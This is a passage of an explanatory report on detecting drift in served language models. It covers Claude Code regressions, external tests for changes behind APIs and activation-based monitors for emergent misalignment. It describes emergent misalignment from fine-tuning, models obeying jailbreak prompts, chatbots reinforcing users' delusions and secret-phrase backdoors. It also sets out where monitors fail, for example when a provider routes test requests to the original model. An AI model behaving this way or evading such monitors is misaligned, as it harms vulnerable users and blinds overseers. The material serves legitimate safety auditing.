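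Smaller losses take more questions to detect. If success in the affected slice fell by only 5 points, the team would need about 1,200 questions in every slice. Slicing also helps only when a fault is concentrated in particular slices, and the compiler fault would have been spread across all of them.

Sticky routing sent some users' whole sessions to a wrong server, so those users experienced the 50-point fall rather than the 0.4-point average across all requests. The company, however, sees everyone's complaints together. If people complain about 5% of normal replies and 15% of faulty ones, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would raise the complaint rate from 5% to 5.08%, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. With 16% of requests affected, the rate would rise to 6.6%.

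### Three product changes in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a second wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect the API, which developers use to connect their own programs to the model.

| Change | Models affected | Duration | Internal checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
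| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | March 26 to April 10 | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use |
| Prompt limiting the length of replies | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | April 16 to 20 | No decline in several weeks of testing |

According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), the effort setting affects how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads, and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. Anthropic lowered the default because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its evaluations had already measured the loss of quality, and a message in the program told users about the change, so the mistake was deciding that the loss was acceptable. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but this was weak evidence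 that they preferred it. Anthropic reversed the change after more complaints.

The bug came from a change meant to make resuming old sessions cheaper and faster. When a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once. Instead it did so on every later turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. A benchmark that runs each task without an hour's pause would not trigger the bug.

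Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from Anthropic. One ran only on internal systems. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug also prevented servers from reusing text they had already processed, which probably used up customers' allowances faster. Monitoring the share of reused text might have revealed the bug without measuring answer quality.

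The new prompt included an instruction to keep text between tool uses to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless a task needed more. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations than before and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the prompt. The earlier evaluations missed this drop because they were too narrow. Dilution does not explain the miss, since the prompt was not limited to a small slice of sessions.

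One drop among many evaluations could also be due to chance. Suppose Anthropic ran 20 evaluations of 1,000 questions each, with a true success rate of 80%. Even if the prompt had no effect, a given model would have about a 62% chance of dropping at least three points on at least one evaluation. The chance of both models doing so on the same evaluation would be only about 4%, if their results vary independently. The agreement between the models is therefore better evidence than the size of the drop. Withdrawing the prompt was also easy, so Anthropic did not need to be certain.

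### When one known cause hides another

On April 14, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had responded to complaints by pointing to the lower default effort. That explanation was correct but incomplete. On Hacker News, where Cherny posts as bcherny, a user replied that Claude rushed to finish its work even at high effort, and Cherny asked for examples to see whether this was a fault or normal variation. One user's impression is weak evidence, but a decline that persists after people undo the known change is a good reason to look for another cause.

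Users' own measurements could be misleading too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become quicker to edit code without studying it first. Laurenzo also reported that its reasoning depth had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny answered that a display setting had removed the full reasoning from locally stored transcripts, which probably affected the analysis. If so, part of the apparent drift came from a change in the logs. The display setting is a weaker explanation for the shift toward editing, because the files also record which tools Claude used.

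### The whole served system as the reference

Willison attributes the 2026 faults to the "harness", the software around the model. If a team runs a frozen reference model and the current model through the same faulty harness, both may perform worse by the same amount, and the comparison will show no drift.

A reference for a served model therefore has to specify the weights, the system prompt, the settings (including the reasoning effort and the rules for choosing tokens), the software (including the client, the routing rules and the compiler) and the hardware. The test sessions should also resemble real ones, with long histories and pauses.

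With such a reference, a team can separate the effect of new weights from that of new software. Suppose the original system passed 80% of tests and the current one passes 78%. If the old weights pass 74% on the current software, the software changes lowered the score by 6 points and the new weights raised it by 4. A team that compared only the two sets of weights on the current software would see an improvement, even though users are getting a worse product.

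Keeping a complete old system running is expensive, and the software changes often. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists more than a hundred releases between April 20 and September 18, 2026, and a team cannot run a 62,000-question test on each one. It could run a small test on every release and a large one at intervals against the same complete reference. Comparing each release only with the last would allow baseline creep.

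### What the remedies would have caught

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live production systems. Live tests would probably have detected the routing fault near its peak, but not in its first weeks. Under the assumptions above, even a test of 1,000 questions a day from August 5 to 28, with the results analyzed together, would have had only a 46% chance of detecting it. The test would also have to spread its questions over many sessions, because with sticky routing, one long session might send nearly all of them to unaffected servers.

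Anthropic also added a test for unexpected characters, which targets the second fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized the company for relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. His criticism is fair in the case of the compiler fault, because a unit test can check whether the approximate method returns the same top token as an exact one, and a single mismatch would reveal a problem. The test would still have had to cover the batch sizes at which the fault appeared. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method.

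Live tests through the API would have found nothing wrong in 2026, because the faults were in products built on top of it. The remedies from that year address different gaps:

| Remedy | What it would probably have caught | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| More staff use the exact public version | Possibly the reasoning bug, since the internal experiment would no longer have hidden it from them | The display change still suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions |
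| Broad evaluations of every prompt change, for each model | The length limit, which such an evaluation did reveal later | Only covers the kinds of task in the evaluations |
| Soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before wider release | Possibly the reasoning bug, as idle sessions accumulated | The length limit had already passed weeks of internal testing |
| Gradual rollout | Large declines, by comparing users with and without the change | Small groups give little power, and some faults grow only after release |

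The routing fault was of this last kind, because the traffic change of August 29 made it far worse. Anthropic would have had to roll out that change gradually too. None of these remedies would have revealed anything new about the lower effort setting, because the company already knew its drawbacks. But a gradual rollout could have shown earlier how strongly users objected to it.

Anthropic says users' reports helped it find the faults in both years. Such reports depend on somebody noticing a problem and wanting it fixed. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user's warning that in automated work, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until three tasks later. And if a change made Claude answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse, the people making those requests would have little reason to report it.

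## Testing from outside whether a model behind an API has changed

Anthropic could trace Claude's faults because it had access to its own servers. A customer who uses a model through an API sees only the replies, and the provider may not announce every update. Outside researchers have therefore developed ways to detect a change from the replies alone.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

An early and widely discussed attempt was by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions on eight tasks. These are some of the results:

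| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime (1,000 questions) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Code passes its tests as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code passes after removal of any extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Answers a question it should refuse (100 questions) | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
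| Answers the same questions inside a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

Individual answers changed more than the averages did. On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

Some of the disagreement between versions is normal variation between runs. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When the researchers ran each version twice, answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% reflects a real change. They report this check only for GPT-3.5 on the survey. The fall in GPT-4's prime-number score is far too large to be noise, but GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 unsafe answers could be chance.

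### Changed behavior and lost capability

Some headlines took the study to mean that ChatGPT was getting dumber. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made more specific objections in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*

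One objection was that the first version of the prime-number test contained only primes. On such a test, a model that calls every number prime scores 100% and one that calls every number composite scores 0%, though neither can tell primes from composites. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, which gave the results in the table. The June version of GPT-4 got 99.8% of the composites right but only 2.4% of the primes, because it called nearly everything composite. The March version scored 84% on the balanced test, which shows that it really had done better with this prompt.

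Most of the March version's advantage came from following an instruction to think step by step. Its answers averaged 638 characters, compared with four for the June version. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version scored 51.0%.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from behavior. A capability is something a model can do with a suitable prompt, while behavior is what it does with the prompt it gets. Models acquire capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat for each update. Later fine-tuning strongly affects behavior. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results. Comparing two versions on a single prompt cannot show whether a capability was lost, so a team would have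 to try several prompts on both and compare the best scores.

Their other main objection was that the June versions wrapped code in marks that format it for display, so it did not run as delivered. With the marks removed, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The test had only 50 problems, so this rise could be chance, but it does not suggest a decline.

The change in behavior still mattered to anyone whose software ran the code automatically. Such changes also matter for safety, since a model that stops refusing dangerous requests is a hazard regardless of its capabilities.

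### Comparing two sets of replies

A benchmark detects changes only in what it scores. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests more generally whether an API gives each possible reply with the same probability as a reference does. The reference can be a model's published weights or the same API at an earlier date. The user collects replies to the same prompts from both and applies a two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that both sets of replies come from the same distribution.

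The test needs a measure of how far apart two sets of text are. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which starts from a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two replies. Their string kernel counts the positions at which both replies have the same token. If y and y′ are two reference replies to a prompt, and v and v′ are two API replies to it, then

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(y, v)].

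The MMD is zero if replies from different sources are as similar, on average, as replies from the same source. Suppose the reference answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the API answers "yes" 60% of the time. Two reference replies match with probability 0.82, two API replies with probability 0.52, and a reference reply and an API reply with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

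For longer replies, this kernel gives

MMD = Σ_i Σ_t (p_i(t) − q_i(t))²,

where p_i(t) and q_i(t) are how often token t appears at position i in the two sets. The test therefore ignores how words combine. If half the old replies are "lock doors" and half are "open windows", and the new ones are "open doors" and "lock windows", the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel cannot separate every pair of distributions. Kernels that can do so usually need far more data.

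Squaring also makes rare changes very hard to detect. If one reply in a thousand comes from a different model, the MMD is a millionth of what it would be if every reply did.

To decide whether an observed MMD is too large to be due to chance, the user can pool the replies, split them at random many times and recompute the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the observed one.

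Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models, using 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage. With an average of ten replies per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, the test had a median power of 77.4% across several alterations, including watermarking and quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save money). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. This worked even when the models were fine-tuned on computer code and tested on the Wikipedia prompts, so fine-tuning for one purpose had also changed replies to unrelated prompts.

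### An audit of commercial providers

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (models as served by particular providers) from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. With the false-alarm rate set at 1% per endpoint, they could expect fewer than one false alarm among the 31. Each audit cost under a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers say they did not share the work with any of the providers before publication.

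The audit shows that the replies differed, but not why they differed or whether they were worse. On a programming test, endpoints with a larger MMD between them tended to differ more in accuracy, but the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation. Two endpoints could also fail the same problems in different ways, giving a large MMD but no difference in accuracy.

Some of the differences these tests detect are trivial. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the MMD test flagged one provider's version of Mistral 7B every time. The provider's software was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, and when the space was restored, the test flagged the model only 21% of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also reports large distances between copies of the same model running on different software,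 and argues that such tests are not fully reliable. In its experiments with smaller models, the test detected quantization less than 20% of the time.

### More sensitive and cheaper tests

Zhu and colleagues' own test needs a local copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one reply from the API and 100 from the local copy. The auditor scores each reply based on how highly the local model ranks each of its tokens among the possible next tokens. If the API runs the same model, its reply's score is equally likely to take any rank among the local scores, so over many prompts the API replies' percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the percentiles bunch together, the models differ.

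The researchers measured the test's statistical power while sending between 0% and 100% of requests to an altered model, then averaged it over that range. Average power was 0.86 or higher for hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards, between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit quantization, and 0.13 or lower for 8-bit quantization, which the test mostly missed. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples within the first pass through the data. It cannot check closed models such as GPT or Claude, because outsiders have no copy to compare with.

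Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the token probabilities that some APIs return along with the text. Their test sends the letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. It averages each token's log probability over ten requests and compares the averages with earlier ones. This works because fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its token probabilities even for an unrelated prompt. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

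For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use "border inputs", which are prompts that leave a model almost evenly split between two first tokens. Let d be the difference between the scores the model gives the two tokens, and T the temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. If no other token is in contention, the probability of the first one is

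1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

When d is zero, each token has a probability of 50%. If an update raises d to 0.05, the first token's probability rises to only 51.2% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.3% at a temperature of 0.01. Three requests for each of five such prompts are enough for a useful test. The researchers found border inputs for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

The table shows costs at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

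| Test | What it needs | Cost | Small changes it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Replies from the API and the reference | $146 a year for hourly checks | 42 fine-tuning steps, more than half the time |
| Rank-based test | Replies and a local copy of the model | 100 API requests and 10,000 local replies per check | 4-bit quantization, some of the time |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | One fine-tuning step |
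| Border inputs | The first token of each reply | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | One fine-tuning step (AUC 0.87) |

These results come from small open models with known alterations. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources, was much harder to detect with log-probability tracking because one LoRA step changed one model's weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

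Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, with none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to discuss the suspected changes, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The border-input test found changes in 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B.

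A dishonest provider could recognize the test requests and send them to the original model. The ordinary questions from real users that Zhu and colleagues send would be harder to recognize than an "x" sent every hour. A cooperative provider could make the check stronger by sharing the random seed used to pick tokens. An auditor running the same model with that seed should get nearly the same tokens, and so could check each reply directly. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this approach with tests that compare only distributions.

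### One API name tested two months apart

None of these tests would reveal whether a chatbot had become more dangerous to a vulnerable user. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied this danger directly in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. In each 20-turn conversation, a language model played a trusting user who, for example, showed signs of mania or was drawn to conspiracy theories. Graders scored the chatbot's harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help.

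In early October 2025, the researchers tested the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" with 14 opening prompts. They compared the results with mid-August results for the same name and prompts from SpiralBench, the benchmark they had adapted. GPT-5 graded both sets. Harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior about tenfold in August, but the reverse was true in October, by a similar order of magnitude.

The results for GPT-4o hardly changed between the two dates, so a difference in the test itself is an unlikely explanation. The October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model is a more likely one. OpenAI says this update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API name points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT is using, so the company had not promised to keep the model behind that name constant.

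Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that such changes make safety testing practically worthless, since their own repeated test found a large change and showed its direction. But it could easily have missed a smaller one. In the October test, human graders gave the model an average harmful score of 1.95 per turn, with a standard error of 0.65. Two independent tests with this precision would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.6 points, so they would not reliably detect a doubling of the score.

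A model can also behave differently through the API than in the product. GPT-4o's harmful score was 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT, where the researchers had to copy every message by hand. An automated test of the API would have been a poor guide to what ChatGPT users experienced.

### What a detected change says about safety

The most sensitive tests are also the least useful for judging whether a change is harmful. Log-probability tracking raises the same alarm for new server software, a safety improvement or a model that has started helping people build weapons. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend using it to trigger a fuller investigation. At the rate of change they observed, a company that relies on ten endpoints would get about nine alarms a year, few enough to test the model's behavior properly after each one.

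A team can also choose a kernel that detects only the differences the team cares about. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to an agent's choice of tools. Its kernel is 1 when two responses to the same type of request choose the same option and 0 otherwise, so differences in wording have no effect. A safety team could do the same with a grader's labels of harmful or harmless. If the harmful share is p for one version and q for the other, the MMD is 2(p − q)², and the test becomes an ordinary comparison of two rates. It then needs enough data to estimate those rates, so it costs more than a one-token test.

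Even a very sensitive test can miss a change that affects only prompts the tester doesn't send. Fine-tuning a model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase would probably shift its other probabilities enough for log-probability tracking to detect the change, but not to identify the phrase. A new filter or routing rule is harder to detect because it can leave the weights unchanged. For example, OpenAI has said it may send sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model. If OpenAI changed how that other model behaves, a test that sends only "x" would not detect it. Comparisons over time also would not reveal a fault that was already there when the tester recorded the reference.

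### Version pinning and its limits

Many providers let customers pin a version, usually by requesting a model name that includes a date. This prevents planned updates from changing a customer's product without warning. It also gives the customer a frozen reference model to test the next version against.

Model names without a date offer less protection. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on February 10, 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that developers could reach it as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on May 28 without renaming it. A researcher who wants to study what ChatGPT users receive has to use such an undated name, since a pinned version may no longer match the product.

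A provider can change what it serves even under a precise model name. The Mistral model that Together AI redirected had a version number in its name. Even if the weights stay fixed, the software that serves them can change, as it did in Anthropic's faults of 2025. Customers who pin a version therefore have a reason to run a cheap change test.

Pinning can also keep a known weakness in use. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 78% of the jailbroken questions, compared with 31% for the June version. A company that stayed on the March version to keep its code working would also have kept the weaker safeguards. It is safer to test each new version promptly and stay on the old one only as long as necessary.

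Providers eventually retire old versions. Anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can keep running it, but users of a closed model have only the replies they saved. They should save the full text as well as the scores, so that a better grader can assess old and new replies together. They still cannot find out how the old version would have answered a prompt they never sent.

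## Tracking drift in a network's internal activations

Anyone with the weights of two versions of a model can compare their internal activations as well as their replies. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. In open models with seven to nine billion weights, each list has about 4,000 numbers. Many traits, such as honesty or flattery, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these lists. Shifting the activations in one of these directions while the model writes makes its replies show more of the trait.

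*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses such directions to detect emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also gave dangerous advice on unrelated questions, and called this behavior emergent misalignment. A developer can test for it during training, but each test requires the model to write many answers and a grader to read them. Recording activations takes less computation because the model only has to process the prompts.

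### Finding a trait direction

The forerunner of this method is the persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is the difference between a model's average activations on its replies that show a trait, such as evil, and on its replies that don't. Nghiem and colleagues instead record the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that ask for it and five that ask for its opposite, and combined each with the same 30 questions. For harmlessness, one system prompt tells the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and another tells it to help regardless.

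This gives 150 activations on each side. If their means are h⁺ and h⁻, the trait direction is

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖,

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. The researchers then run 115 neutral prompts through the original model and the updated one. If the mean activations are h₀ and h₁, the drift along the trait is

(h₁ − h₀) · d,

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

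As a made-up example with three numbers instead of 4,000, suppose the mean activation is (5, 3, 2) when the model is prompted for power-seeking and (2, −1, 2) when it is prompted for the opposite. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Version | Mean activation on neutral prompts | Position along d | Drift along d | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
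| Original | (2, 1, 2) | 2.0 | | |
| Update A | (3, 3, 2) | 4.2 | +2.2 | 2.2 |
| Update B | (6, −2, 2) | 2.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Update B has moved more than twice as far as update A, but only A has moved toward power-seeking.

Nghiem and colleagues do this for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (accepting correction). They divide each drift by the length of h₀, because that length differs about 80-fold between models. All seven directions come from the original model and stay fixed during training.

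### From drift to an alarm

The seven drift readings do not directly measure how often a model will misbehave, so the researchers fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers from the readings. They fine-tuned four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) with LoRA, using 1,000 examples at a time, and saved a copy, or checkpoint, every ten training steps. Each checkpoint answered 72 open-ended questions, which GPT-4o graded. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned.

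| Used for | Training data |
|---|---|
| Fitting the monitor | Insecure code |
| | Mostly harmless requests, with some harmful ones that the assistant obeys |
| | Bad medical advice |
| | School mathematics, as a harmless control |
| Testing the monitor | Number sequences with sinister associations |
| | Risky financial advice |
| | Subtly wrong medical, legal and security advice |

The test data contained 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms were early warnings, raised in training runs that later became dangerous.

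The test data resembled the fitting data more than this suggests. Two of the three test sets consist of harmful advice, like the medical advice used to fit the monitor, and the third, number sequences, did not make these models misaligned. The researchers therefore refitted the monitor without any harmful advice and tested it on such advice. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the fitting data included a set of stories praising reckless sports. Without those stories, it missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen and Gemma.

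The failure was inevitable for those two models because none of their remaining checkpoints had a misalignment rate above 6%. A random forest predicts by averaging the rates in its training data, so it could not have predicted more than 6%. A developer who wants such a monitor first has to produce some misaligned versions of the model on purpose.

The low false-alarm rate also depends on using a random forest. Gradient boosting, a similar method, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 11.6% of safe ones. The two methods had performed about equally well in cross-validation on the fitting data, so a developer would have had little reason to choose the random forest.

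The labels also limit what the monitor can detect. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in a thousand, a sample of 72 answers has only a 7% chance of containing one. Even one would leave the model far below the 6% line, so the monitor would be trained to classify the model as safe.

### Whether the internal signal comes first

The model became dangerous in 24 of the test runs. In those runs, the monitor raised its alarm before the measured change in behavior in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The lead averaged 0.4 training steps and was longest for Llama trained on risky financial advice, at ten steps, which is the gap between two checkpoints.

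This result partly follows from the design. The researchers fitted the monitor to predict the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, so a perfect monitor would have had no lead. To test whether activations give early warning, they would have to fit it to predict the rate at a later checkpoint.

Early warning may be possible because an activation can shift slightly on every prompt, whereas a misaligned answer either appears or does not. If 1% of answers are misaligned, a sample of 72 has a 48% chance of containing none. Kaplan used the same monitoring code on a reasoning model and found that its internal readings moved long before its answers did. Kaplan also cites CANARY, a 2026 method that detects harmful training data from changes in a model's internal states. According to its developer, the model's replies show no sign of the harmful data when it makes up less than 7.5% of the total.

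### Distances without a direction

A simpler monitor could measure only how far the activations have moved, not in which direction. One such measure is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In the three-number example, it is 0.08 for update A and 0.30 for update B, so the harmless update, B, has the higher reading.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures whether two models find the same prompts similar to each other. Let each row of X hold the old model's activations on one prompt and each row of Y the new model's, after subtracting each model's mean over all prompts. Then

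CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is now the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two patterns are the same apart from rotation and scale. CKA can compare layers of different sizes, which a trait direction cannot.

CKA subtracts the mean activation, so it stays at exactly 1 if an update adds the same vector to the activations on every prompt. CKA would therefore not detect a uniform shift toward power-seeking, which is the kind of change a trait monitor measures. More generally, Ciaperoni and colleagues point out that CKA can locate a difference between two versions without establishing that the difference affects the behavior in question.

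Nghiem and colleagues compared their monitor with several alternatives on the same 468 checkpoints:

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one persona vector, "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Distance moved in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
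| Size of the weight change overall | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

How well a seven-direction monitor works depends on which directions it uses. A monitor based on unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and one based on random directions missed 43.9%.

Even training on harmless data moves the activations. To separate this effect from misalignment, the researchers fine-tuned each model twice on the same sports prompts, once with reckless completions and once with careful ones. Ciaperoni and colleagues call for placebo controls of this kind. For Llama, the careful version's total drift across the seven traits was 72% of the reckless version's, yet 22.2% of the reckless version's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the careful version's. Without refitting, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints in this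 experiment and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

The same experiment shows why one distance threshold would not work for every model. The activation in the careful version of Llama moved by about 0.41 times its original length, compared with only about 0.28 times in the reckless version of Qwen, yet Llama gave no misaligned answers and 7.4% of Qwen's answers were misaligned.

Long training makes false alarms more common. During 626 steps of training on ordinary instructions, the models stayed safe, but an alarm based only on distance along the main axis of drift went off at about 69% of checkpoints. A version that also accounted for the number of training steps raised almost no false alarms and still detected every dangerous checkpoint in equally long training on risky financial advice.

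### Comparing the features that two models have learned

A trait monitor measures only traits chosen in advance, whereas in model diffing researchers first find what has changed inside the model and then work out what the change means. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) applied model diffing to OpenAI's GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers can often work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it most strongly.

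The team ran the original model and a fine-tuned one on 44 prompts and ranked the dictionary's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000, adding the feature's direction to the activations and checking how the replies changed. This left ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

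The toxic persona feature sometimes indicated that a training procedure would cause misalignment before the sampled answers showed it. The feature's activation rose when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect. This is better evidence of early warning than the timing results from trait-space monitoring, though the researchers had chosen the feature by studying models that were already misaligned.

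*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature could raise the misalignment rate of a well-behaved model to as much as 62%.

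Steering matters because a feature's activation may rise during fine-tuning without affecting the behavior. However, Wang and colleagues' method requires prompts that bring out the behavior and a grader that recognizes it, so it is better at explaining a known fault than at finding an unknown one.

Their dictionary also comes from one model, so it may have no entry for a feature that fine-tuning created. This may not matter much, because Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Galichin and colleagues which found that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has. If that holds generally, it helps explain why trait directions from the original model still work on later checkpoints.

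A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning one dictionary from both models. It approximates the old model's activation a and the new model's activation b on the same text as

a ≈ Σ f_j u_j and b ≈ Σ f_j v_j.

The strength f_j of each feature is the same for both models, but its vectors u_j and v_j can differ. If u_j has zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the new model.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains two ways a crosscoder comparison can wrongly identify a feature as new. Training penalizes the crosscoder for using many features, which can shrink u_j, the feature's decoder vector for the old model, to zero even though the old model uses the feature too. The old model may also represent the same concept through a different combination of features.

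The opposite error, missing a real difference, is more serious for drift detection. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a standard crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at a time, and nearly all of them represent what the two models share. Because the differences are small after narrow fine-tuning, the crosscoder rarely learns features for them. The paper proposes adding a term to the training objective that favors reproducing the difference b − a.

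### Reading the weights directly

Comparing weights is more complete than comparing activations in that it captures every change fine-tuning makes to a model, including changes that no test prompt would trigger. But it is hard to tell from the weights what a change does. The results of Nghiem and colleagues show that the overall size of the weight change is a poor guide, and the sizes in each layer are only somewhat better. For example, a thousand examples of good advice may change the weights as much as a thousand examples of bad advice.

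The direction of the weight change may be more informative. Kaplan reports that Fierro and Roger found preliminary evidence in 2026 that it can be used to detect emergent misalignment. A developer could compare a new model's weight change with the changes from earlier fine-tuning known to be harmful. Like the trait monitor, this comparison would probably work best when the new fault resembles an old one.

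### When the monitor itself goes out of date

Developers also use activations to check individual texts. A safety classifier may estimate whether a comment is toxic from the activations of a model that has just read it. If the developer updates the model but not the classifier, the activations the classifier receives no longer mean quite what they did before the update.

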